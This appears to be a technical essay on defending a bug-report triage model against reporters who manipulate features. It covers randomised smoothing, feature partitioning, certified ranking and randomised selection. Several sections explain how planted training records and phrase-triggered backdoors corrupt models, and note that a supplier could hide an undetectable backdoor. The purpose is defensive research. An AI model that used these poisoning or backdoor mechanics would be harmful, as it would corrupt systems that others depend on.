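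The guarantee also requires that every computation after the noise use the controlled features only in their noisy form. Many networks have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. One that starts before the noise and ends after it carries the clean value past the noise. The code around a model can also leak clean values. If the company randomises the laboratory box but gives the model a narrative signed with the laboratory's name, the noise achieves nothing. Less obviously, a program that divides the number of crashes by the length of the report lets the length affect a feature that should belong to r. Lecuyer and colleagues had to remove a similar step, which rescaled each image, because it made the sensitivity depend on the image.

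### Why private training does not help here

"Differentially private model" usually means a model whose training was private. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can contribute to a weight update and then adds noise to the update. The database here is the training set, so the guarantee is that adding or removing one training example would hardly change which model training produces. It does not limit how that model uses the features of a new report.

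Privacy for the training data and invariance to a controlled feature are separate properties. Suppose the company ignores its training data and always uses the rule "flag the report if the laboratory box is ticked". This rule is perfectly private for the training data (ε = 0) because no record affects it, yet the reporter controls every decision. Conversely, a model that does not take the box as an input is exactly invariant to it but may have memorised its training records word for word.

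*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, with some experimental support. It uses PixelDP's connection in reverse, arguing that if a model provably gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of inputs, its answer reveals little about which of those inputs someone submitted. The paper tests this on an attack that reconstructs faces from a classifier by observing how its answers respond to small changes in the input. Averaging the classifier's answers over noisy inputs cut the attack's success from 73% to 21% while keeping accuracy at 98.4%. With DP-SGD, similar protection reduced accuracy to 61.7%. Although the attack concerns privacy rather than ranking, it exploits the model's response to its input, which private training does not directly limit.

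Private training can still help a triage team that retrains its model on past reports, because it limits how much one planted report can change the next version. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of planted reports grows, since by group privacy ε is 100 times as large for a hundred reports as for one.

Feature differential privacy is even easier to mistake for a guarantee about controlled features. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides each record x into a public part Ψ(x) and a private remainder. Two training sets are neighbours if they differ in one record, x in one set and x′ in the other, and Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′). Training on either set must give nearly the same distribution of models. For example, someone training an image generator on photographs of cars could treat everything except the licence plates as public. The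 guarantee would limit how much the generator could reveal about any one plate. It would not hide whether a particular car was in the training set, since the public part may identify it.

The weaker requirement allows better models. Mahloujifar and colleagues split the training objective into one part that uses only public features and another that also uses private ones, and scale the noise only to the second part. They draw a separate random batch of records for each part, because sharing a batch could reveal which records were in it and weaken the guarantee. On photographs of animal faces, with blurred versions treated as public, the method reduced a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones from 286.7 to 101.9 at ε = 8.

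If a triage team treated r and the correct severity as public and the reporter's narrative as private, this guarantee would limit how much the narrative of one past report could influence the next version of the model, but the rule that flags every report with a ticked box would still satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

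## When it is unknown which features are controlled

Deleting a feature, verifying that a model ignores it and adding noise to it all require knowing which features an adversary controls, and sometimes nobody knows. Suppose the company ranks reports by 25 signals from separate sources, such as its own crash test, error counts from customers' machines, vulnerability databases and outside scanners. An adversary may have broken into one or two of these sources, but the company doesn't know which. It can't delete all 25 signals, so it needs a guarantee that holds whichever one or two sources the adversary controls.

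Write x for the whole input and m for the largest number of features the adversary can change. The condition is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x in at most m features.

No useful model satisfies this for every x, even with m = 1. Changing one signal at a time can turn any report into any other, so if no single change ever altered the output, every report would get the same output. The guarantees therefore apply only to individual reports. If a report's signals agree, its output may stay the same when several of them change, but a single change may alter the output for a borderline report.

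The company also has to justify its choice of m. Breaking into three independent databases is harder than breaking into one. But if the features are public comments, one person can open fifty accounts, so a guarantee against two hostile comments offers little protection.

### Randomised smoothing

The best-known method, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), turns any classifier f into a smoothed model g. For an input x, g returns the class that f predicts most often on copies of x with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to each feature. PixelDP, described above, works in much the same way, but Cohen and colleagues' analysis is tighter.

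Suppose there are two classes and f chooses the leading one with probability p. Then no change to x of length less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer of g. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The proof looks for the most fragile classifier that is consistent with p. Moving the input by a vector v moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by v. Many classifiers give the leading class a share p of the original cloud. The one that gives it the smallest share of the moved cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to v, and for that classifier the share falls to

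Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Because this worst-case classifier could be the real one, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

With the same noise and p, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of only about 0.28. PixelDP describes the noise by a single pair (ε, δ) that must hold for every set of outcomes, while Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case for the one probability that matters.

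For a large network, p must be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet in 2019. The smoothed model was correct and certified on 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, and on 12% at a radius of 3. The number of copies also limits the radius, since certifying 4σ requires about 100,000 copies even if they all get the same answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the model, making certification nearly ten times faster.

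The smoothed model abstains when the vote is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can exploit this, because a change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to even. If staff read every report on which the model abstains, this gives an adversary another way to get a trivial bug read. The company could require the leading class to keep, say, 60% of the vote after any allowed change, which would reduce the radius in the example from 1.16 to 1.04.

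### Noise and the number of features

The formula for R doesn't contain the number of features d, but the total noise grows with d. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that noise of standard deviation σ on each feature moves the input by about σ√d, whereas the certified radius is about 4σ at best. With 25 features, the input moves by about 5σ, but with a million it moves by about 1,000σ, so the model has to classify inputs far more distorted than any the certificate covers.

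Other kinds of noise don't avoid the problem. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound by Wu and colleagues that applies to any continuous noise symmetric about zero. It limits the radius to less than 5/√d times the length that the noise stays within with probability of about p. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a related limit in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* for an adversary who can move every feature by a small amount. For a broad class of noise distributions, the largest amount that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and they showed that Gaussian noise achieves that rate.

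These limits matter less when features contain much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so a photograph with twice the width and height tolerates twice the noise and gets twice the radius. The company's 25 signals probably overlap much less than neighbouring pixels do. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that certificates can reach a larger radius if they use more information about the model than its vote shares, which might also help here.

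### Discarding impossible copies

Noise also creates impossible reports, such as one with a crash count of −3. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding these copies before the vote can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the system discards nine copies out of ten, and 90% of the remaining ones vote "High". The formula for R requires the share of all copies that vote "High", which is 9%. The share of copies that survive also changes as the input moves, and the proof of the formula doesn't account for that.

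Their simplest counterexample has one feature and σ = 1. The filter keeps only copies below −1, which belong to class 0, and above 1, which belong to class 1. For an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the surviving copies vote for class 0, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Including the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. Class 0 then has 18.4% of all copies and class 1 has 13.6%, and half the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.184) and Φ⁻¹(0.136) gives the correct radius of 0.1.

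Khilji and colleagues found this error in a released system, which discarded copies on which the model was less than 90% confident. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 60% of images counted as correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 under the faulty calculation. Under the corrected one, 32% did, compared with 39% for the same model without a filter. In a sample of 128 images, they found 12 whose label could be altered by a change smaller than the claimed radius.

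Discarding impossible copies is safe when the allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point between two allowed inputs is also allowed. Separate upper and lower limits on each feature meet this condition, but either-or rules usually don't. Repairing copies with a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative crash count with zero, is always safe because the repair acts as the first step of f and the theorem holds for any f. For triage, repairing impossible copies therefore seems better than discarding them.

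### Features that can take any value

Smoothing certifies a distance, which the company must convert into a number of features. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, changing m of them moves the input by at most √m. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers any change to one feature, but not every change to two, which can move the input by 1.41. Covering five features at p = 0.99 would take noise with σ = 0.96. With that much noise, even the best guess at a single yes-or-no signal from its noisy value would be right only 70% of the time. A feature with no upper limit, such as a download count, can move the input any distance unless the company caps it.

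A certificate can therefore miss very simple manipulations. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that read a summary of network traffic and flag attacks. Here the attacker is known to set 14 to 27 features directly, including packet sizes and the on-off flags in packet headers, so Li adds noise to only those. On one dataset, this cut the model's abstention rate from 68% to 8%.

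Most of that benefit came from training the model on the same kind of noise it received in use. Li's method certified only 4 to 19 percentage points more cases on that dataset than a method that added noise to all features both in training and in use. Models trained without noise were correct and certified in 14% to 57% of cases, compared with 68% to 100% for models trained with it.

Li's certificates are meant for attackers who change each controlled feature by at most 5% of its range. Flipping a flag changes it by 1, but the median certified radius was between 0.45 and 0.96, so the certificate for a typical case doesn't cover an attacker who flips even one flag. Li lists the flags among the features an attacker can set.

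One remedy is to count changes to categories separately from distances in numerical features. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does this for a linear model of census income. The model is correct and certified on over 30% of records up to a distance of 1.9 if no category can change, but no record is certified beyond 0.75 if any two categories can change.

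Levine and Feizi introduced randomised ablation, which doesn't use distance, in 2020. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) describe in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, the method runs the model repeatedly, each time keeping a few randomly chosen features and hiding the rest, and returns the most common answer. If a run hides every feature the adversary changed, the model's input is the same as it would have been without the attack.

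Suppose each run keeps 3 of the company's 25 signals. There are 2,300 ways to choose three, and 1,771 of them include neither signal in a given pair, so an attack on that pair leaves 77% of runs unaffected. The attack can change the leading class's share of the vote by at most 23 percentage points. With two classes, a class with more than 73% of the vote therefore stays in the lead whatever two signals are changed. Against four signals, the share has to exceed 92%. Against five, no share is enough, because more than half of the runs include at least one of them.

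The company could run all 2,300 combinations and avoid sampling error. With more features this becomes impossible, so the method instead uses up to 100,000 random combinations per prediction.

### A separate model for each group of features

Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method is both faster and stronger. Feature partition aggregation divides the features among several submodels, trains each one on its own features only, and lets them vote. A changed feature can then affect only one vote. Switching a vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the answer survives any change to

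⌊(votes for leader − votes for runner-up − t) / 2⌋

features, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the company trains 25 submodels, one for each signal, and they vote 18 to 7 that a report is serious. The gap is 11, or 10 after allowing for a tie, and each switched vote narrows it by two, so the certificate covers five signals. If an adversary switches five votes, the result is 13 to 12 and the report still counts as serious. A sixth switched vote would reverse the result. This certificate is exact and needs no sampling.

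A submodel can use more than one feature. If one database supplies ten features, the company should assign all ten to the same submodel, so that whoever controls the database gets one vote instead of ten. The certificate then counts compromised sources, which are usually easier to reason about than features.

The method also works for scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd predict a number by taking the median of the submodels' predictions. With 25 submodels, the median is the 13th-lowest score. An adversary who controls two signals can move the median no lower than the original 11th-lowest score and no higher than the original 15th-lowest. If those scores are 6.4 and 7.2, the severity score stays between them, which limits both promotion and suppression.

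The table compares the two methods on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. The Weather task is to predict temperature to within 3°C, and the Ames task is to predict house prices to within 15%. A median certificate of 4 means that, on at least half of the test cases, the model is correct and stays correct when any four features change.

| Dataset | Features | Median certificate, partition / ablation | Accuracy, partition / ablation | Speed advantage of partition |
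|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 4 / 1 | 76.1% / 75.2% | 3,134 times |
| Ames | 352 | 3 / 1 | 65.5% / 67.2% | 1,082 times |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 12 / 10 | 87.2% / 93.1% | 235 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 / 10 | 62.4% / 64.7% | 743 times |

On Weather and Ames, the partition method used ensembles of decision trees, which ablation generally can't use. It still had larger certificates and better accuracy than ablation when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear submodels. For ten-class image datasets, they added a run-off in which every submodel chooses between the top two classes. This raised the median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13.

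The guarantee also covers the training data. If an outside scanner gave false values for every past report, only the submodel that uses the scanner's signal was trained on them. If an adversary corrupts signals 3 and 8 during training and signals 8 and 11 in a new report, that counts as three corrupted signals, because signal 8 is counted only once. The main result assumes that the past severity labels are correct.

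### When few features carry the signal

Voting works well only if many of the submodels are accurate on their own. Suppose three of the 25 signals are each right 95% of the time, the other 22 are no better than coin flips, and all the errors are independent. A vote of all 25 is then right only 72% of the time, because the 22 useless signals can outvote the three useful ones. The vote is both right and certified against one changed signal in 56% of cases.

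Dropping the uninformative signals solves most of the problem. A majority vote of the three useful signals is right 99% of the time. In 86% of cases all three are right, which certifies the answer against a change to any one of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise advise spreading the useful information evenly across the submodels. The company can certify answers against more changes only if it finds more signals that are informative independently of each other.

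With three signals, no rule can protect both classes against two changes. The company could flag a report if any one signal indicates that it is serious. A report with all three signals indicating this would still be flagged if the adversary changed two of them, but a single false signal would cause a trivial report to be flagged. If only the crash test separates serious reports from trivial ones, and the adversary might control the crash test, no model can be both accurate and robust.

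Splitting the features also loses information about how they interact. For example, the version a bug affects is little help in judging its severity without the version customers use. If those two facts go to different submodels, neither submodel can compare them. Giving both to the same submodel allows the comparison, but grouping features this way leaves fewer submodels to vote.

### Planted training records

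Partitioning the features doesn't protect against someone who plants whole reports in the training data, because every submodel learns from its own part of each planted report. Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation instead divides the reports among the submodels, so a planted report can change only one vote.

Private training also limits the effect of a few planted records, as described above. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this means for an attacker who knows the whole training set and the learning method, but not the random noise. Let J(D) be the attacker's expected cost after training on the clean data D. The cost is a non-negative measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes k records to produce D̃, and training is ε-differentially private, then

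J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

This follows from group privacy. The attacker therefore has to change at least (1/ε) ln τ records to divide the cost by τ. With ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 records and dividing it by ten takes at least 24. That is weak protection for a company that trains on reports from the public, since one person could submit 24. In experiments, Ma and colleagues found that their attacks worked with enough planted records, but less well than the bound allows. Private training may therefore be a better defence than the theorem proves, though stronger attacks could reach the bound.

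The two methods protect against different adversaries. If one compromised scanner alters its signal in all past reports, k equals the size of the training set and the privacy bound is useless. A partition of the features loses only one vote in that case.

### One certificate for training and prediction

In a backdoor attack, the adversary changes both the training data and the input to the trained model. They might plant trivial training reports that contain an unusual phrase and are labeled "serious", then put the phrase into a new report. A certificate has to cover both changes together.

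*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats training and prediction as two noisy steps and combines their privacy guarantees. A single pair (ε, δ) describes most kinds of noise only loosely, and the looseness grows when steps are combined. The paper therefore uses the privacy profile δ(ε), which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε.

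f-differential privacy is an equivalent description. Suppose an observer sees the output and has to decide which of two neighbouring inputs produced it. For each rate α at which the observer wrongly rejects the first input, f(α) is a lower bound on how often they wrongly reject the second. (Here f is a curve of error rates, not the model.) The paper proves how to convert each description into the other. Profiles are more practical because existing software can combine them for different kinds of noise.

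The certificate follows from the definition of differential privacy. If the leading class has probability p before the attack and p′ after it, then p ≤ e^ε p′ + δ(ε) for every ε, positive or negative. Rearranging gives p′ ≥ e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)). With two classes, the answer is therefore safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)) > 1/2.

PixelDP uses one pair, whereas this condition uses the best of all pairs. For Gaussian noise on the input, this condition gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius.

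One of the paper's theorems combines deep partition aggregation with any noise at prediction time. Suppose the company divides its training records into N groups, trains one submodel on each, and picks a submodel at random for each noisy run. If the adversary changes R records and the prediction noise has profile δ_b, the combined profile is

δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

The chance of picking a submodel with a planted record is at most R/N, and the theorem assumes that the adversary controls such a submodel completely. In all other runs, only the prediction noise matters.

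For example, with 100 groups, noise with σ = 0.5 and a leading class with probability 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64 without planted records. It falls to 0.54 with 10 planted records and reaches zero with 40.

Because the theorem allows any prediction noise, the company could use randomised ablation instead and cover features that take any value. When each run keeps 3 of 25 signals and the adversary controls two, δ_b is 0.23 for every ε ≥ 0. Ten planted records raise the combined value to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.23, or about 0.31. A report is then safe if its leading class has more than 81% of the vote, compared with 73% without planted records. The drawback is that each submodel learns from only a hundredth of the records.

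The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 produced joint certificates for divided training sets and for DP-SGD, the private training method described above. For DP-SGD with planted images only, the new analysis certified more images than earlier work by Liu and colleagues, and it corrected an error in how that work treated groups of planted records. Certified accuracy fell with longer training. Certifying DP-SGD takes a lot of computation because it requires training many models to estimate p.

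The joint tests also allowed only small changes to the test image. In one set of tests on MNIST, the limit was 0.2, which a visible trigger could easily exceed. The certificate assumes that the company runs the training. A dishonest supplier could build a backdoor into the model, possibly one that nobody can detect.

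## From bounded scores to guarantees about ranked lists

Several of the methods above bound each report's score. Training for stability and averaging over noise both limit how far a feature can move the score, and the median of many submodels stays between two known values. But staff read the top 50 reports whatever their scores, so the company needs a guarantee about each report's rank.

### Why a bounded score does not fix a rank

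The example of reports Q and X showed that a small rise in one score can swap the reports on either side of the cutoff. A tighter bound on the adversary's influence makes such swaps rarer but cannot rule them out, because two scores can always be closer together than the bound. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two candidates with 51% and 49% of a vote. A shift of two percentage points barely changes the scores but reverses the order. Theorems about ranking often avoid the problem by assuming a minimum gap between scores, but real data often has no such gap. Many of the top-rated films on Netflix, for instance, have nearly identical average ratings.

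In a queue of 1,000 reports, close scores are normal. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, neighbours are 0.01 apart. If the model rounds to one decimal place, as CVSS does, about ten reports share each score, and the tie-breaking rule determines which of them staff read. If that rule favoured longer reports, reporters could win ties by writing more.

### The condition for a top-k certificate

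Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest scores that the adversary can give report i. If the adversary can manipulate only report X, the other scores are fixed. X then stays out of the top k if at least k other reports score above u_X, and stays in if fewer than k others score l_X or more. In the table near the start, Q ranked 50th with a score of 7.3 and X ranked 51st with 6.9. If controlled features can move a score by at most 0.2, X can reach only 7.1 and stays out of the top 50.

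If the adversary can manipulate every report, the worst case for keeping X out is that X rises to u_X while all the others fall to their lowest scores. The conditions become:

- X stays out if at least k other reports have lⱼ > u_X.
- X stays in if fewer than k other reports have uⱼ ≥ l_X.

If every report has the same bound δ, two neighbours are now guaranteed to keep their order only if their scores differ by more than 2δ, instead of δ. Q can fall to 7.1 and X can rise to 7.1, so the tie-breaking rule decides their order. The table shows what a bound of 0.2 guarantees when 1,000 scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 10.

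| Reports the adversary can manipulate | Certain to be in the top 50 | Undecided | Certain to be out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report in question | Places 1–30 | Places 31–70 | Places 71–1,000 |
| All reports | Places 1–10 | Places 11–90 | Places 91–1,000 |

One guarantee needs no bound on scores. If a report's own score is fixed and the adversary can manipulate m others, the report can fall at most m places, because each of the others can overtake it only once. A report in place 30 therefore stays in the top 50 if the adversary manipulates any 20 others, however far they rise.

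The company could have staff read every report that could belong in the top 50. No manipulation could then hide a report that did belong there, but staff would read 90 reports a day instead of 50. Liang and colleagues' "inflated top-k" method usually adds fewer. It returns extra items only when scores are nearly tied at the cutoff, and it guarantees that if two sets of scores are less than ε apart, the two lists share at least k items. So if the original list has exactly 50 reports, all 50 stay on the list after the manipulation, although the manipulated report may be added. With ε = 0.2 and only two reports near the cutoff, the method returns both if their scores differ by less than about 0.14.

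Liang and colleagues designed the method for a different disturbance, the loss of one training record, and it suits an adversary who controls only a few reports. The method measures the distance between two sets of scores as the square root of the summed squared changes, so moving all 1,000 scores by 0.2 gives a distance of 6.3.

### Certified ranking for text

Search engines have a similar problem because website owners compete for places in the results. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, presented CertDR as the first certified defence for neural ranking models. They consider an attacker who replaces words with synonyms in documents ranked below the top K, and a certificate guarantees that none of these documents can enter the top K. The certificate covers promotion but not suppression, because this attacker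 does not edit the top K documents.

CertDR makes many copies of a document, replaces each word in them with a random near-synonym, and averages the model's scores, which run from 0 to 1. Swapping a word for a synonym changes this average only partly, because the two words have many near-synonyms in common. If the shared fractions for the replaced words are o₁, o₂ and so on up to o_E, the average can rise by at most

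1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_E.

The list is certified if the score gap between places K and K + 1 exceeds the maximum amount by which any lower document's score can rise. The certificate holds even if the attacker rewrites all the lower documents at once, because each still scores less than the untouched document in place K.

The possible rise grows quickly with the number of words replaced. If every pair of synonyms shares 99% of its near-synonyms, replacing 10 words allows a rise of 0.10, and replacing all 58 words of an average passage in the test data allows 0.44. Wu and colleagues let the attacker replace every word. Using BERT, an early language model, they could certify the first ten places for 9.5% of 200 passage searches and 3.0% of 200 searches over longer documents. They could not certify the first 50 places, the number that matters in the triage queue, for any search. Averaging also made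 the rankings worse. The longer-document searches fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how near the top the first relevant document appears.

CertDR also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, dropped that assumption. Their method hides a random share of the words in each of many copies and averages the scores. As with ablation, an attack affects only the copies that show something the attacker changed. Suppose a text has T words, v of them stay visible, and the attacker changes R. The chance that at least one changed word stays visible is

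q = 1 − C(T − R, v) / C(T, v),

where C(n, v) is the number of ways to choose v words from n. The average score can therefore rise by at most q, and a gap larger than q between places K and K + 1 is enough for a certificate.

Liu and colleagues' theorem allows a much smaller rise than this, and it is wrong. It multiplies q by 1/C(T, v), the probability of any single choice of visible words, which q already accounts for. A two-word text with one word visible in each copy shows the error. Suppose the model gives 0 to both original words and 1 to the word the attacker substitutes for one of them. The average score rises from 0 to 0.5, but the theorem allows at most 0.25. For a 58-word passage with 60% of its words hidden, the extra factor is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the condition as printed would certify almost any list without exact ties.

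The theorem contains another factor, β, which comes from work on classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) bounds the fall in a class's probability by βq, where β is the probability of that class among the copies that show a changed word. When bounding a fall, β depends on the original text, which the defender has, but when bounding a rise, it depends on text the attacker has not yet written, so the safe value is 1. Liu and colleagues instead estimate β by sampling.

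They report certificates for the first ten places on 58% of searches, and for over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text. These figures depend on the faulty theorem. With the correct bound and β = 1, ruling out an attack that changes 17 of 58 words would take a gap of 0.89, even with 90% of the words hidden. Ruling out a one-word change would take a gap of 0.10.

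RobustMask is more convincing as an empirical defence than as a certified one. On TREC DL 2019, a standard set of web searches, stuffing a document with the search terms succeeded 92.9% of the time against undefended BERT. Success fell to 33.3% with 60% of words hidden and to 11.9% with 90% hidden. (The table's caption labels these figures defence success, but the text treats them as attack success.) Hiding 60% of words barely affected normal rankings on MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing searches, where the score for the first relevant result fell from 34.3 to 34.1 out of 100. But the attacks changed at most 5% of each text.

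Both certificates limit how many words can change but don't restrict which features affect the ranking. A reporter who writes the whole narrative can change every word, so q equals 1, and no gap between scores can exceed 1. The certificates also treat all words alike. Changing a single version number may turn a trivial report into a serious one, but a model certified against one-word changes could not move that report into the top 50. Liu and colleagues' analysis covers only replaced words, so it leaves out an attacker who appends comments.

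### Choosing reports at random

If selection is random but favors higher-scoring reports, a small change in a report's score can slightly change its chance of selection instead of making it swap places with a nearly tied report. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, chooses a report with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its score. A larger τ makes the choice more random.

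To fill 50 places, the company draws repeatedly from the reports that remain. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, describe an equivalent procedure that is easier to analyse. The company divides each score by τ, adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, and takes the 50 highest results. Report i makes the list if its result exceeds t, the 50th highest result among the other reports. For a given t, this has probability

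1 − e^(−λ), where λ = e^(sᵢ/τ − t).

If the adversary lowers the score by δ, λ shrinks by a factor of e^(δ/τ). The curve 1 − e^(−λ) starts at zero and flattens as λ grows, so the probability shrinks by at most the same factor. This is true for every t, and t does not depend on sᵢ, so it is also true on average:

Pr[i selected after] ≥ e^(−ε) · Pr[i selected before], with ε = δ/τ.

By the same argument, raising the score by δ multiplies the chance by at most e^ε.

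Suppose one controlled feature can move the score by at most 0.2 and the company sets τ to 0.4, which gives ε = 0.5. If staff would inspect a report with probability 0.60, an adversary who changes the feature cannot lower that below 0.60 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.36. Goldberg and colleagues also bound the absolute change, here at about 0.18, which raises the guaranteed minimum to about 0.42. With six such features, ε is 3 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.60 × e^(−3), or about 0.03. The absolute bound no longer helps because it exceeds 0.60.

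The adversary could also raise the scores of the other reports. Raising all of them by 0.2 raises t by at most 0.5, which lowers the guaranteed minimum by another factor of e^(0.5). Together with the change to the report's own feature, this takes the minimum from 0.36 to 0.22.

All these figures depend on a proven limit on how far the adversary can move the score, which randomness alone does not provide. If the feature can move the score by the full 10 points, then at τ = 0.4 the factor is e²⁵, or about 70 billion. To get ε = 0.5 without a proven limit, the company would have to set τ to 20. In a queue with evenly spaced scores, staff would then have about a 6% chance of reading a report that scores 10 and about a 4% chance of reading one that scores 0.

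Even with a proven limit of 0.2, random selection means missing some serious reports. At τ = 0.4, staff would read the highest-scoring report in that queue only about 84% of the time, and the 50th-highest about 41% of the time.

### Lotteries for borderline cases

Research funders already use lotteries to choose among similar proposals. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes the rule used by the Swiss National Science Foundation. The foundation gives each proposal a range of plausible scores and draws a line at the k-th highest estimate. It accepts proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and holds an equal-chance lottery among the rest. The company could treat the undecided places in the table above the same way.

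But sharp boundaries between the groups bring back the sudden jumps. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries*, eight proposals compete for two awards. One proposal is certain to win, and two others each have a ½ chance of getting the second award. If one review of a fourth proposal goes up by a point, that proposal enters the lottery. Its chance jumps from 0 to ⅓, and the chances of the other two drop to ⅓. In real review data, changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance by more than 0.3.

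Goldberg and colleagues propose the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which the chance of selection rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between two scores. The procedure shifts the line up or down until the chances sum to the number of places. In the queue with evenly spaced scores, a slope of 1 per point would mean that staff always read a report that scores 10, read one that scores 9.5 half the time, and never read one that scores below 9.0. Moving a report's score by 0.2 would change its chance by at most 0.2. That is about the same limit as for the exponential mechanism above, but unlike with that mechanism, staff would not miss the top report. For 50 places and 1,000 candidates, the lottery's worst-case loss of quality is within about 5% of the lowest that any equally smooth rule can achieve, unless the required smoothness is extreme.

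The exponential mechanism may still protect better, however, against an adversary who wants to hide a report. A score change of 0.2 can cut a report's chance of selection from 0.15 to zero in the linear lottery, but only to 0.09 under the exponential mechanism.

### Incentives and similar cases

Limiting a reporter's influence also limits what the reporter can gain by lying. Suppose a bug is worth $1,000 to its reporter if staff read the report, and an honest report has a 10% chance of being read. The honest report is then worth $100 on average. With ε = 0.5, exaggerating can raise the chance to at most 16.5%, which adds at most $65 on average.

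This was the original purpose of the exponential mechanism. McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* used it to design auctions whose participants have little reason to lie, even if they form coalitions. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) defines the resulting property, approximate truthfulness. If benefits are measured from 0 to 1, no participant can gain more than a small fixed amount by misreporting, whatever the others do.

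Approximate truthfulness is a weak reason to expect honesty. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* points out that if people have little influence, every strategy is nearly optimal for them, including lying. Exaggerating a bug report takes almost no effort, so $65 would be reason enough to do it. The paper's solution is to run, with a small probability, a second mechanism designed only to draw out the truth. A triage team could do something similar by thoroughly investigating a few random reports and penalising reporters whose claims are false.

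The same kind of bound appears in fairness research as the principle of treating similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues formalised it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). For a randomised rule M and any two people x and y, they require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different the people are and D measures how different their chances are. Let D be the largest difference between the logarithms of two probabilities, and let two versions of a report that differ only in controlled features be at distance ε. The requirement is then the multiplicative bound, and distance zero gives exact invariance. It also applies to two different reports in the same queue, such as a polite and a furious account of equivalent crashes. A rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies it, so the company still needs a separate measure of how well the rule finds serious reports.

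### Repeated submissions

A bound on a single draw may mean little over many draws. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a report that stays in the queue until staff read it, with a new draw each day. If the daily chance of inspection cannot fall below 0.36, the report has at most a 10% chance of being unread after five days. Repetition helps the company in this case because the attacker has to succeed every day. If the attacker controls six features and the minimum daily chance is 0.03, the upper limit is 86%.

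Repetition helps an adversary who needs to escape inspection only once. Suppose moderators inspect each of a spammer's posts with probability 0.60. If the spammer publishes five posts and the draws are independent, at least one escapes with probability 0.92. Manipulating the controlled features to lower each post's inspection probability to 0.36 raises the chance that at least one escapes only to 0.99. Most of the spammer's success comes from the number of posts, which the bound does not limit.

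Someone who wants attention can also submit many copies of a report. If a trivial report has a 1% chance of inspection, manipulation with ε = 0.5 can raise this to at most 1.65%. Submitting 100 unmanipulated copies gives about a 63% chance that staff inspect at least one. Manipulating all 100 can raise that chance to at most about 81%.

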